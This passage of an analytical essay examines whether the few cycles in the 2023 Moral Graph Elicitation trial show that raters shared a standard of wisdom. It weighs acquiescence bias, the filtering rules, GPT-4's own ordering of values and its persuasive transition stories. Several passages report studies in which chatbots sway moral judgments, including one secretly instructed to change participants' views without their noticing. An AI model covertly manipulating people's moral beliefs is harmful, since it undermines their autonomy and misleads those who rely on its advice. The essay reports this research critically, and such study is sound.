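Random link strengths have a ρ of 0, so their expected cyclic share is L ÷ E. For the 2023 graph, if connected, this is 16 ÷ 100, or 16%, so random noise would look 84% consistent. If raters had compared all 3,570 pairs, the expected cyclic share would be about 98%. A researcher who found a cyclic share of 8% in the moral graph should compare it with 16%, not with 100%, and would get a ρ of 0.25, halfway between noise and perfect consistency.

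Even a contest that is cyclic by design can show no cycles in a small sample. Strang and colleagues note that if three players each pick rock, paper or scissors at random, they form a cycle only if they all choose differently. This happens in 6 of the 27 possible cases, and the results of the other 21 fit a ranking.

They also warn against filling in missing comparisons at random, which makes a network look much more cyclic than it is. So a sceptic can't test the moral graph by assigning random directions to the 3,470 pairs without links, because raters might have been consistent about those pairs too.

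Strang and colleagues' method would use more of the information in the 2023 trial's votes, much of which is lost when each vote is reduced to an arrow. Suppose each winner in one cycle of three has a 51% chance of beating the next, and in another cycle the chance is 99%. Each counts as one cycle, but the method's measure of cyclic strength is 0.07 for the first and 7.96 for the second. If A beats B and B beats C with 99% probability, while C beats A with 49%, there is no cycle to count, but the measure is still 5.29. A moral graph drawn from majority votes could hide near-cycles like this one, which would be visible in the individual vote totals.

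The measure could also give some indication of how many qualities lie behind the judgments. In simulations with 1 to 25 traits, Strang and colleagues found that ρ fell as the number of traits rose, so competition became more cyclic. If values differed in many independent qualities and different qualities mattered in each comparison, we would expect a larger cyclic share than if one quality decided every comparison. The estimate for the 2023 graph would be rough, though, because the graph has only about 16 independent loops.

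### When the choice of pairs inflates reliability

Exam researchers have met a related problem in comparative judgement, a way of marking essays. Examiners repeatedly say which of two essays is better, and a statistical model turns their answers into a scale. The usual measure of quality is scale separation reliability, an estimate of how much of the spread in scores reflects real differences between essays. To save time, some systems use adaptive pairing, in which software uses earlier results to pick each pair and tends to match essays that seem similar in quality.

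Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can inflate reliability substantially. They obtained values above 0.8 even when the judgments were random and no essay was really better than another. This can happen when an essay wins its first few comparisons by luck. The software then mostly pairs it with other early winners. It is rarely compared with the early losers, some of which might have beaten it, so the accidental gap between the two groups remains.

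In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking*, Bramley and Vitello later tested adaptive pairing with real examiners and 150 essays from a 2014 English exam. Separate sets of examiners judged adaptive and random pairs. The estimated reliability was 0.97 with adaptive pairs. To see how much of this came from the choice of pairs, the researchers had examiners compare every pair in a subset of the essays, and the estimate fell to 0.84. Random pairing gave 0.72, but its scores agreed slightly better with other measures of the students' ability. The examiners therefore did share a standard, but the adaptive method exaggerated the precision of its scores.

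The criticism changed how companies ran these assessments. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) reports that one provider, Digital Assess, made its pairing less adaptive, and that No More Marking, the largest platform, stopped investigating an adaptive scheme of its own. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* describes the dispute, from Bramley's simulations to the software team's remedy.

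Klingefjord and colleagues describe no step in Moral Graph Elicitation that chooses pairs based on the results of earlier comparisons, so the inflated figures from exam marking don't carry over directly. In both cases, though, any measure of consistency covers only the pairs selected for comparison. If the language model tended to propose pairs with an obvious winner and pass over the difficult ones, the links would look more orderly than the raters' opinions about all 85 values are.

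## One-way questions and the removal of disputed links

The coin-flip baseline treats both directions of a link as equally likely, which would suit a trial where raters saw two values side by side and said which was wiser. In the 2023 trial, raters instead judged a story about a person who had already moved from one value to the other, so the question already contained a direction. The researchers then left some pairs out of the graph based on the votes. Either step could have reduced the number of cycles.

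### What a "no" can mean

Raters might read a story about an adviser who used to comfort people in distress and now asks them hard questions, and be asked whether the adviser became wiser. A rater who says yes supports a link from comfort to hard questions. A rater who says no may think comfort is the wiser value, which would support a link the other way. But she may also think that the two values serve different purposes, that the adviser was just as wise before, or that the story is silly, and none of these three opinions supports a link in either direction.

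Klingefjord and colleagues list three possible answers, and "no" covers all these reasons. The Meaning Alignment Institute's version had four options, one of which let raters say that the person had lost wisdom. That answer suggests a link in the reverse direction, but neither publication says that enough such votes would create one.

If raters could only accept or reject the links that the software proposed, the finished graph could have no more cycles than the list of proposed links, whatever the raters thought about wisdom. This is because rejecting a link can break a cycle but cannot create one.

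The opinions of the three raters discussed earlier form a cycle, from rules to comfort to hard questions and back to rules. The graph shows this cycle only if the software proposes all three moves. If the third story runs from rules to hard questions instead, the rater who prizes certainty votes no, the pair gets no link, and the graph does not record her disagreement with the others.

The one cycle that the researchers found means that either the list of proposals contained a cycle or votes for a loss could reverse a link. In the first case, it matters how many cycles the list contained. If it had ten separate cycles of three links and only one survived, the raters must have been discriminating, because people who approve 95% of proposals would keep about 86% of such cycles (0.95³), or eight or nine of the ten. If the list had only one cycle, the raters removed none. Neither publication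 reports how many cycles were on the list.

### Raters who agree with any plausible story

Now suppose that 70% of raters say yes to any plausible story, whichever way it runs. If each link has 15 votes, the highest average possible in the trial, a majority is eight or more, and the chance of getting one is

Σ C(15, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 8 to 15

or about 95%. Out of 105 proposals, about 100 would become links. The graph would be a nearly complete copy of the list of proposals, and it would be acyclic if the list was.

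The same raters would also have approved the opposite stories, so if the researchers had shown every pair in both directions to different groups of 15, both stories would have won a majority for about 90% of pairs (0.95²). The graph would have been full of two-value cycles, in which A is wiser than B and B is wiser than A. When raters see only one direction, their habit of approving either story looks like agreement about wisdom.

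Voting makes this worse because it turns a moderate tendency in each person into a near-certain result for the group. This helps when the tendency comes from knowledge, but if it comes from a habit of agreeing, the majority will approve almost anything it is shown.

The coin-flip baseline is the wrong comparison for raters who approve everything, because their graph would contain as many cycles as the proposals did. If the proposals contained no cycles, a graph without cycles would be just as likely whether or not the raters shared a standard, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

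### How strong the habit of agreeing is

Acquiescence bias, or agreement bias, is the tendency to answer "yes", "true" or "agree" regardless of a question's content. Hill and Roberts measured it in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2022), using 53 questions in six surveys of about 8,000 people in the United States and China. They wrote two opposite versions of each question and randomly chose which one each person saw. One person might judge the statement "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump", and another the statement that he did not. Without agreement bias, the share of people who call the first statement true should match the share who call the second one false.

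The share of people who agreed with a statement often differed widely from the share who rejected its opposite. Of the people who read that the FBI director had told Congress about newly discovered emails in October 2016, 64% agreed. Of those who read that he had not, only 22% disagreed. The bias also affected questions about what people ought to do. Twenty-four percent agreed that ordinary people sometimes need to be a little violent to make sure votes are counted correctly, twice the share who rejected the opposite statement. On all but one of the 53 questions, the original wording produced a higher estimate of belief than the reversed wording. Paying people for correct answers did not solve the problem.

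Later work suggests that acquiescence bias is smaller among careful respondents. In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, another team reanalysed the 2020 US survey, run on the online platform Lucid, and found an average gap of about 15 points between the two wordings on its questions about news from the 2016 election. In August 2025 the team repeated the experiment with 2,193 people on Lucid and 3,036 on Bovitz, a panel with better response quality. The gap was about 12 points on Lucid and 5 on Bovitz. On Lucid, people who claimed postgraduate degrees showed the most bias, which the researchers attributed to inattentive and fraudulent respondents. Attention checks did not fully remove this pattern.

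These gaps can be translated into votes on stories. If raters would split evenly on every story without agreement bias, a 15-point gap between the two wordings means that 57.5% say yes to a story and 57.5% say yes to its opposite.

| Gap between the two wordings | Source of the gap | Share saying yes to either story | Chance that 15 votes give a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Bovitz panel, 2025 | 52.5% | 58% |
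| 15 points | Lucid, 2020 | 57.5% | 72% |
| 42 points | FBI question, 2020 | 71% | 96% |

The 70% in the example therefore requires a bias near the top of the measured range, or a more typical bias combined with something else, such as a persuasive story. With a gap of 5 or 15 points, many proposals would fail. These failures still wouldn't create cycles, but they would raise the share of proposals that never became links, which the researchers have not published.

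Applying these figures to the moral graph involves some guesswork, because most of Hill and Roberts's questions were about facts. The bias was generally larger in China, and Hill and Roberts suggest this may be because many of the questions there concerned American conspiracy theories that respondents had never heard of. People may agree more readily when they have no opinion of their own, and few have a ready opinion on whether a fictional parent became wiser by giving up discipline for curiosity.

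However, participants in the 2023 trial had just spent several minutes discussing their values with a chatbot, which should discourage people who click through surveys for money. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, an online panel that neither of these studies used. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026), which covers 160 tests, also found that the size of the bias varies across samples and topics, so no single figure can be applied directly to the moral graph.

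### Balanced and forced-choice questions

Hill and Roberts recommend asking both versions of a question and combining the answers. If the bias is equally strong in each version, then

belief = (original + reversed) ÷ 2

bias = (original − reversed) ÷ 2

where "original" is the share who agree with the original statement and "reversed" is the share who disagree with its opposite. For the FBI question, this gives a belief of 43% and a bias of 21 points. An apparent majority of 64% turns into a minority, and under a majority rule that would be enough to remove a link.

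The correction would be rougher for the moral graph, because someone who rejects both stories may think the two values are unrelated. It would also require stories in both directions.

Another option is to ask questions that people can't answer by simply agreeing. The American National Election Studies, a long-running series of surveys of US voters, asks people which of two opposing statements is more likely to be true, and then how confident they are. Hill and Roberts conclude that this probably limits the bias toward agreeing better than the usual formats do, although it can still affect the confidence question. They also tried a multiple-choice format and found no evidence that it worked better. In *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity*, using scales with equal numbers of statements in each direction changed the estimated relationships between attitudes, but the results also depended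 on the statistical model. Balanced wording can therefore reduce the bias, but it doesn't show for certain what people believe.

The answer options in the 2023 trial therefore matter. A question answered with yes, no or not sure invites agreement. Offering a gain in wisdom, a loss, a parallel concern and unsure is closer to asking a balanced question, because no option simply agrees with the questioner. If raters saw these four options, the wording alone probably biased them less, though the story still argued for one side. Both versions let people say they were unsure, and in the Bovitz survey question wording mattered most when "Not sure" was available.

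The August 2023 design allowed for a less one-sided task. In one passage, the Meaning Alignment Institute planned to ask participants whether similar values were more or less comprehensive versions of each other, or needed to be balanced. In another, participants would decide whether some other value was more comprehensive than their own, which is a one-way question. The trial used the one-way form and added a story about a fictional person.

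The effect of that choice is unknown, because the paper contains results for only one version of the question. A commenter on *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, the researchers' announcement on the online forum LessWrong, said his "biggest question so far" was whether they had collected data on what happens when the process changes in sensible ways.

### Two accounts of how votes become links

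The 2023 report and the 2024 paper describe the next step differently.

| | Meaning Alignment Institute, October 2023 | Klingefjord and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers available | Gain, loss, parallel concern, unsure | Yes, no, not sure |
| Rule for making a link | Most raters see a gain, few see the opposite, and answers vary little | A majority sees a gain |
| Size | 71 candidate links with enough votes | 100 links |
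| Left out because of disagreement | 2 of the 71 candidates | About 4% |
| Treatment of cycles | No links "where there would be loops in the graph" | One small cycle found, and its links ignored in the ranking |

Under the 2023 rules, the researchers first looked for agreement on direction and discarded a link if "a substantial minority" thought it should run the opposite way. They then discarded links whose answers had high entropy, a measure of how widely answers are scattered. It is calculated as

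H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of raters who chose each option. With four options, entropy runs from 0 if everyone gives the same answer to 2 if the answers are split evenly.

Some invented votes show how these rules differ from a simple majority:

| Gain | Loss | Parallel | Unsure | Entropy | 2023 rules | Simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | Probably a link | Link |
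| 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | No link | Link |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.72 | Depends on the cut-off | Link |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1.78 | No link | No link |

The second row shows why the researchers needed a separate check on direction. Its 8 to 7 split is as disputed as a pair can be, yet its entropy is well below that of the third row, where four times as many people see a gain as a loss. The entropy check removes different pairs, those where raters have no clear shared opinion about how the values are related.

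A simple majority rule would keep both of these pairs, but their direction would depend on a vote or two, or on a weak preference. Such links are more likely to point against the others and complete a cycle. The 2023 rules should therefore produce a graph with fewer cycles than a simple majority rule would from the same votes.

The two descriptions of the rule may be compatible. Klingefjord and colleagues mention the majority rule in a caption and write elsewhere that they omit a pair when they cannot resolve a conflict between its values. The caption may just be a short version of the fuller rule. It is harder to explain why one publication lists four answers and the other three. The researchers might have combined "loss" and "parallel concern" into "no" when they wrote the paper, or changed the question between versions of the software.

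The totals don't match either. If the 2023 rules removed only the two disputed candidates, 69 links remained, compared with 100 in the paper. If the researchers reached 100 by requiring fewer votes, some of those links rest on very few opinions.

Two out of 71 is 2.8%, not 4%. If a third link was removed because of a loop, the share would be 4.2%, which rounds to 4%, but this is a guess. Klingefjord and colleagues don't say what their 4% is a percentage of.

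The Meaning Alignment Institute also calls the two discarded links "bidirectional". This could mean that raters gave conflicting answers to one story, or that the software wrote stories in both directions and raters supported both. In the second case, the trial already contains a few of the reversed comparisons that could reveal agreement bias.

The 2023 report refers readers to a public repository that may answer some of these questions. It contains the code, an export of the graph and details of how the researchers generated it. The code should show the cut-offs for a substantial minority and for high entropy, neither of which appears in the report or the paper. If the export includes votes on rejected pairs, anyone could rebuild the graph using a simple-majority rule and count the cycles again.

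### The rule against loops

The most serious discrepancy concerns cycles. If the researchers refused every link that would have completed a cycle, the graph would have none by construction, and we could learn nothing about the raters by counting them.

The rule can be read in several ways, however. In a footnote, the institute mentions three checks on each link but describes only two. The missing check may be the one on loops, or it may be a minimum number of votes. "Loops" may also mean only pairs of values linked in both directions, in which case the rule would just repeat the check on disputed links.

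Klingefjord and colleagues write that they identified one small cycle and ignored its links when aggregating the graph. This suggests a third reading, in which they counted the cycles first and removed the links afterwards. That order fits the August 2023 plan to find cycles in the data and then undo the links involved. It is also the most natural way to reconcile the two publications, because a rule that blocked every cycle from the start would have left none to report. If this reading is correct, the count of one is a real result, at least for the links that had passed the other checks.

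The order of these steps matters because removing very few links can make a sparse graph acyclic. Removing one link breaks a cycle, so a coin-flip graph, which has 3.6 cycles on average, would take at most 3.6 removals on average, and usually fewer because long cycles tend to share links. If the paper's 4% refers to the graph's 100 links, about four pairs were omitted, which could be enough to make a typical random graph acyclic if they were chosen to break cycles.

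Removing four links for any other reason would make little difference. Adding four links back to the random graph of 100, with directions set by coin flips, would raise the expected number of cycles of three or four values from 0.97 to 1.11. In the more tightly connected arrangement with 17 groups of five values, it would rise from 12.3 to 14.0. Disputed links may be somewhat more likely than others to complete cycles, but restoring a few of them would not make an orderly graph disorderly.

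The researchers made their process strict ("conservative," in their words) because they preferred to give no guidance where people disagreed. This is a reasonable way to build an alignment target, but it makes the number of cycles in the finished graph less useful as a measure of agreement.

### What two disputed links out of 71 imply

A defender of the shared-standard reading can fairly reply that the filter removed little if raters disputed only 2 of 71 candidate pairs. The small number also shows that the raters were not openly divided into two equally large camps with opposite ideas of wisdom. If they had been, each vote would have been equally likely to be for a gain or a loss. With 15 votes per pair, and at least five on each side needed to make a pair disputed, we would expect raters to dispute about 63 of the 71 pairs.

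However, the number is small mainly because few people chose "loss". If 30% had chosen it for each story and the rest had seen a gain, about 34 of the 71 pairs would have been disputed. At 15% we would expect between four and five, and at 10% about one. We would expect two if roughly one rater in eight chose "loss".

Raters would rarely choose "loss" if they shared a standard and the stories described real improvements. They would also rarely choose it if they tended to agree with whatever they were shown, because choosing it means saying that someone who describes a personal discovery has become less wise. "Parallel concern" and "unsure" are milder ways to disagree, and neither counts as a vote for the opposite direction. If 70% of raters saw a gain, 10% saw a loss and 20% gave one of the milder answers, they would look nearly unanimous about direction, even if they would have given the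 same answers about the reversed stories.

Knowing how many pairs failed the entropy check would help to separate these possibilities, but the Meaning Alignment Institute reports only the two that failed because of direction. Suppose that 57% of raters saw a gain, 12% saw a loss and the rest divided evenly between the milder answers. That is about what we might expect from people with no strong opinion and an ordinary agreement bias. The entropy would be about 1.66, so a strict cut-off would remove many such pairs without counting them as disputed. If the check removed many pairs, the graph contains mostly the comparisons that raters found easy. If it removed few, far more than 57% of raters must usually have seen a gain, which agreement bias of the usual size could not explain unless the stories also influenced them.

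## Directions and stories written by a language model

Raters in the 2023 trial could respond only to moves that GPT-4 had chosen. They read about each move in a story that GPT-4 had written to make it look like progress. Both the choice of direction and the story could have kept cycles out of the graph.

### From discipline to curiosity and back

GPT-4 grouped cards by whether one could be a wiser version of another, so the process already included a judgment about wisdom before any rater saw a pair. A chain of further prompts then produced the story. Klingefjord and colleagues print the whole chain for one pair from the parenting scenario, the move from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity" in the context "When motivation is an issue".

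The discipline card lists inspiring examples, role models, strategies for instilling discipline, and the sense of achievement from disciplined actions. The first question in the chain was what both values were really about. GPT-4 answered, in the voice of the fictional person, that the point of instilling discipline had been to foster achievement and personal growth. The next question was what the move had clarified about the first value, and GPT-4 answered that curiosity can drive growth more powerfully than discipline alone.

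GPT-4 then reworked the items on the discipline card. It added curious people who achieved great things to the inspiring examples, replaced strategies for discipline with guiding someone towards their passions, and described achievement as more fulfilling without a forced routine. After these steps, which raters never saw, GPT-4 wrote the first-person story about astronomy.

The prompts asked how the move was an improvement and never whether it was one. Klingefjord and colleagues also don't explain what decided which of the two values came first. The same chain would work with the cards exchanged:

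| Step | GPT-4's answers, from discipline to curiosity | Possible answers, from curiosity to discipline |
|---|---|---|
| What both values are about | Achievement and personal growth | Achievement and personal growth |
| What the move clarified | Curiosity can drive growth more powerfully than discipline alone | Curiosity gets people started, but most growth comes after the novelty has gone |
| How an item on the old card changes | Strategies for discipline give way to guiding people towards their passions | Guiding people towards their passions now includes helping them through the dull parts |

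An invented story for the right-hand column might read: "I used to think curiosity was all anyone needed. I took up Italian, the guitar and beekeeping, and dropped each within weeks. My neighbour practises the cello every morning, whether she feels like it or not, and one winter I decided to copy her. I practised the guitar for half an hour a day. By spring I could play a piece I had loved for years, and I was more curious about music than ever. I realised that I had needed a steady routine as well as curiosity."

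This story fits the paper's definition of a gain in wisdom about as well as the original. It names the same shared good, and the narrator no longer needs to choose by the old value because the new one covers what mattered about it. A parent whose child gives up every hobby might find it more convincing than the original.

Other moves in the graph are just as easy to reverse. The Meaning Alignment Institute reports a consensus that it is better to help someone confused about a choice engage with their confusion than to help them follow their intuition. But a story that goes the other way, about a woman who overanalysed every decision until she learned to trust her gut, would also be familiar.

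One participant supplied a real example. Her card, "Religious Adherence", ended up in a part of the graph where the winning value was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which stresses a person's own relationship with their faith and their own conscience. She had described her life moving in nearly the opposite direction, from a concern with herself that would have led her to have an abortion as a student to a more mature faith guided by the Bible.

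Raters might have rejected these reversed stories, which would be good evidence that they had their own standard. The published results don't include this comparison.

### What an ordering does and what persuasion does

GPT-4 might have chosen directions by its own consistent ordering of values, which raters then accepted. That would be enough to prevent cycles. Alternatively, its stories might have persuaded raters to accept any move, in either direction, though persuasion alone would not prevent cycles.

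Suppose GPT-4 in effect scores every value and only proposes moves from a lower score to a higher one. Then no chain of proposals can return to its start. Rejecting proposals cannot create a cycle, so the finished graph will have none, however the raters vote.

The raters could even vote by flipping coins. A group of 15 would then have a one-half chance of approving each proposal under a simple majority rule, so 200 proposals would yield about 100 links. The resulting graph would be about the size of the 2023 graph and would contain no cycles, even though the raters had no standard.

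If GPT-4 had no ordering of the values and picked each direction at random, but its stories persuaded raters to approve every one, the finished graph would have as many cycles as the coin-flip baseline. Persuasive stories can therefore lead to a graph with few cycles only if the directions GPT-4 proposed already formed few cycles.

The table shows the expected number of cycles in a graph of 100 randomly placed links:

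| What the raters do | GPT-4 follows one ordering | GPT-4 picks directions at random |
|---|---|---|
| Vote at random | 0 | 3.6 |
| Approve every story | 0 | 3.6 |
| Apply one shared standard without error | 0 | 0 |

Finding only one small cycle is evidence against the two combinations that produce 3.6. It does not distinguish among the other four, including two in which the raters have no common standard.

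In the earlier example with 17 groups of five values, coin flips would produce about 12 short cycles, so a count of one would be strong evidence of orderly judgments. But those judgments might be GPT-4's rather than the raters'. GPT-4 formed the groups, and if it chose several pairs from a group in a single answer, its earlier choices were in its context when it made the later ones.

### How consistent models' orderings are

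The strongest evidence that language models have stable orderings comes from *Utility Engineering* by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They sampled groups of three outcomes and calculated how often a model's preferences formed a cycle. Cycles were less common in larger models, and in the largest the probability fell below 1%.

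At that rate, a model proposing links in the grouped arrangement, which has about 34 triangles, would create about 0.3 three-value cycles on average. Choosing each link's direction by coin flip would create 8.5. If GPT-4 had been that consistent about wisdom, its proposals would have contained almost no short cycles for the raters to remove.

However, the figure describes averages. Models often favour an option because of its position in the question, so Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers. A model may choose a direction for a transition story in a single request, with no averaging.

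*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) asked five models which of two short scenarios was morally worse. Each scenario violated one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical well-being. The study tested all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of answers for each model and 60 in all.

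In 36 of the 60 sets (60%), a model's answers fitted a single ranking of the principles. For GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, this was true of 10 of its 12 sets. The overall rate is far above chance. Seven principles can be ranked in 5,040 ways, while 21 two-way choices have about 2.1 million possible outcomes, so coin flips would fit a ranking only 0.24% of the time. We would expect no such fits by chance in 60 sets.

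The rankings were orderly but much less stable. Reversing the order of the two scenarios changed the ranking, or the pattern of inconsistencies, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, the reversal moved physical harm from the worst violation to second from last in Grok's ranking.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models had consistent rankings, and these were nearly the same. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, averaging produced a ranking that didn't match the model's answers in any single set. The fifth model, Llama 4, was inconsistent even after averaging. At least 11 of its 35 groups of three were still circular, more than the 8.75 that coin flips would produce on average.

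Mazeika's figure may therefore overstate how consistent a model is from one request to the next. The models that Wasson and colleagues tested also answered without reasoning first, whereas GPT-4 worked through several steps before writing each story. The researchers leave open whether such reasoning makes a model's choices more orderly.

Models that judge written answers, which developers often use to rank other models, are not fully consistent either. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found circular preferences in all four of its test scenarios when GPT-4-Turbo, a version of GPT-4, was the judge. These cycles generally became more common as the competing models came closer in quality, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, did worse. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that an earlier attempt to fix the problem with six different prompts brought only limited improvement. This matters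 for the moral graph because GPT-4 compared cards that it had grouped by similarity, and those may be the hardest to rank consistently.

*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) points to a similar mix of order and instability. Some models' moral choices nearly fit a stable ordering, but models were also highly sensitive to prompt wording and context.

GPT-4 probably had a partial ordering of this kind. If it followed that ordering in nine proposals out of ten, short cycles would be rare in a random graph even before any rater voted. In the grouped arrangement, about four short cycles would remain, so the raters or a more consistent model would have to account for the rest of the order.

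### Whether the model's ordering is also the raters'

A model's ordering might favour particular values. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared how ten models and thousands of Reddit users justified their verdicts on 1,618 everyday dilemmas. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for the Reddit users' ten most common. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the users'.

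Such a leaning could help explain why "Informed Autonomy" rose towards the top of the abortion scenario. If GPT-4 shared the leaning that Russo and colleagues measured, it might have written more stories that ended in autonomy than began there. The number of proposals in each direction and the share that raters approved would help settle this.

A model and its raters may also agree because they have learned from the same culture. Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences of larger models resembled one another more closely, and they suggest overlapping training data as the reason. In the study by Wasson and colleagues, the averaged rankings put violations of physical care first and violations of loyalty last, as most people had done in an earlier experiment. (The physical-care scenarios were also more severe, so this may partly reflect how bad the examples were.)

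If GPT-4 learned a common idea of wisdom from human writing, its proposals would follow that idea, and raters who shared it would approve them. The graph would then reflect a shared standard, even though the model had done most of the ordering. But the raters' votes would add little evidence for that standard unless the raters had some chance to disagree.

### Whether the stories persuade

Experiments on moral advice suggest that a chatbot can sway many people's moral judgments in either direction. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked people recruited through a US online panel whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. They ran the study in May 2023, a few months before the first report on the moral graph. Before answering, participants read advice for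 or against pushing the stranger, with or without an argument, attributed either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral advisor. The researchers analysed the answers of the 1,269 people who correctly recalled the advice and its source.

| Source and form of the advice | Judged pushing right after advice to push | Judged pushing right after advice not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
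| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

Majority voting would turn these swings into firm, opposite verdicts. In the first row's case, if one group of 15 people read ChatGPT's argument for pushing and another read its argument against, the first group would vote that pushing is right and the second that it is wrong about 92% of the time. A researcher who showed people only one of the arguments would see what looked like broad moral agreement.

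Adding an argument to the advice made no significant difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a painful dilemma welcome any advice that relieves them of it. Judging whether a fictional parent has become wiser is less painful, so advice may have less effect on that judgment. But if people are influenced mainly by which option the advice favors, making the stories less eloquent would not necessarily remove the influence.

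Conversation can also shift moral views, and the change can last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and others with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

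When the chatbot argued for stricter standards, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 among the 26 people in that comparison. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 in a comparison of 47 people. Both changes were still present two weeks later, while ratings in the control condition stayed about the same. The chatbot almost always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way on their own, which could explain the changes. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation.

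Participants rated the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, so people may be unable to tell when a model has influenced them. The model in the moral graph trial could therefore have influenced participants even though they were satisfied with the process and with their value's place in the graph.

However, in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), which compared younger and older adults, most participants kept their original view on each of two trolley dilemmas after reading a model's counterarguments. About 32% reversed their judgment of one dilemma, and about 37% reversed their judgment of the other. But these participants had already committed to an answer, whereas raters of the moral graph usually first saw a pair of values alongside a story favouring one direction, so they had less to defend.

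None of these experiments used transition stories, and people may resist a story about a stranger more easily than advice to themselves. Participants in the trial ranked neither igniting curiosity nor fostering a healthy family environment above the other, which may be a sign of resistance. If they rejected a persuasive story about moving from one value to the other, then the stories couldn't persuade people of every move. But the paper doesn't specify whether GPT-4 wrote such a story, and if it didn't, the example isn't evidence about persuasion.

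### The researchers' own cautions

Klingefjord and colleagues call susceptibility to model bias an "obvious drawback" of the method and write that more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway participants. They suggest replacing the generated stories with real ones from participants' conversations, which would give raters evidence that at least one person had made the move. The model would still have some influence, because it would select the stories and might edit them.

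In its October 2023 report, the Meaning Alignment Institute hopes that a superintelligent AI could extend a moral graph by proposing new values and links for humans to check. It sets three conditions. The reasoning behind each link must be hard to counterfeit, meaning that the AI cannot produce reasoning that "sounds good" for arbitrary links. Humans must still be able to check the reasoning, and a long series of sound steps must not lead to a biased or bizarre graph.

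The first condition applies equally to GPT-4 and the 2023 raters. The reversed story about the guitar suggests that good-sounding reasoning is already easy to produce for at least some moves. The institute says the trial shows that people can assess the quality of claimed gains in wisdom. The trial would show this only if raters approved sound moves and rejected unsound ones that came with equally good stories, and neither publication reports that they did. The experiment by Krügel and colleagues adds a further difficulty, because if people follow a bare recommendation as readily as a reasoned one, a model's advice may sway them without any reasoning.

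### Larger and synthetic moral graphs

A graph made entirely by models would show how much order they contribute without human raters. In 2024, the Meaning Alignment Institute listed a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" among its projects as funded and in progress. Klingefjord and colleagues wrote the same year that they were training a model on a "new, larger moral graph". The institute's 2023 report had already proposed a global graph covering 100 cases instead of three, at a cost of $50,000 for participants and computing.

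In *Wise AI*, the grant page for this work, Klingefjord promised an open model, a dataset and an academic paper within four to six months. His final report on the grant says only that other sources had provided the rest of the funding, and refers readers to the institute's newsletter.

The Meaning Alignment Institute did release a model, *WiseLLama-8B*, in 2024. According to its model card, the researchers trained it on synthetic conversations. They used a chain of prompts to identify what was important to attend to in each user's situation, then to write a response that took it into account. The card describes no step in which a person or model compares two values, so this process would not produce a moral graph. The card also states that the model has no accompanying paper. In 2025, Edelman and colleagues still illustrated Moral Graph Elicitation with the abortion question from the first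 trial.

The institute does not appear to have published either the larger graph or the synthetic one, and no count of their cycles is available. If the synthetic graph had as few cycles as the 2023 graph, after allowing for its size and number of loops, the original result could be explained without human agreement. If it had many more, the human raters probably removed cycles that the model had proposed.

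The 2023 trial may already allow a small version of this test, because GPT-4's proposals formed a graph before anyone voted. Anyone with the full list of proposals, including the moves that raters rejected, could count the cycles in that graph and see how many the votes removed.

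## Splitting comparisons by context

When cycles are counted within each context, two contradictory links from different contexts do not form a cycle. The count can therefore be lower than one that ignores contexts, even when the raters' judgments are the same.

GPT-4 wrote the context phrases from the three scenarios. The Meaning Alignment Institute reports that participants saw these phrases when they voted on a link, but none of the answer options it lists would have let them accept the move and object to the phrase, for example because the move seemed wise in far more situations than the phrase covered.

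### A cycle that depends on how contexts are counted

Suppose raters approved these three moves between cards from the parenting scenario. The first comes from the 2023 trial, and the other two are invented.

| Move | Context |
|---|---|
| Discipline → curiosity | When motivation is an issue |
| Curiosity → healthy family environment | When parent and child argue every day |
| Healthy family environment → discipline | When the child stays up all night |

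If we pool the contexts, the three links form a cycle. PageRank then gives all three values the same score, so we can't use the graph to choose between them. If we keep the contexts separate, each has one link and a clear winner: curiosity in the first, a healthy family environment in the second and discipline in the third.

Keeping the three contexts apart seems right here, because a parent could sensibly hold all three opinions. But the boy in the scenario might be unmotivated, at odds with his parents and awake until dawn, so that all three contexts apply at once. A chatbot advising his parents would then face the cycle again. In a demonstration by Klingefjord and colleagues, GPT-4 describes the state of a conversation in a short phrase, matches it to the contexts in the graph and uses the values that won there. This works well if one context fits each moment much better than the others,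 but if several fit equally well, something outside the graph has to determine which one to use.

### How many cycles survive the split

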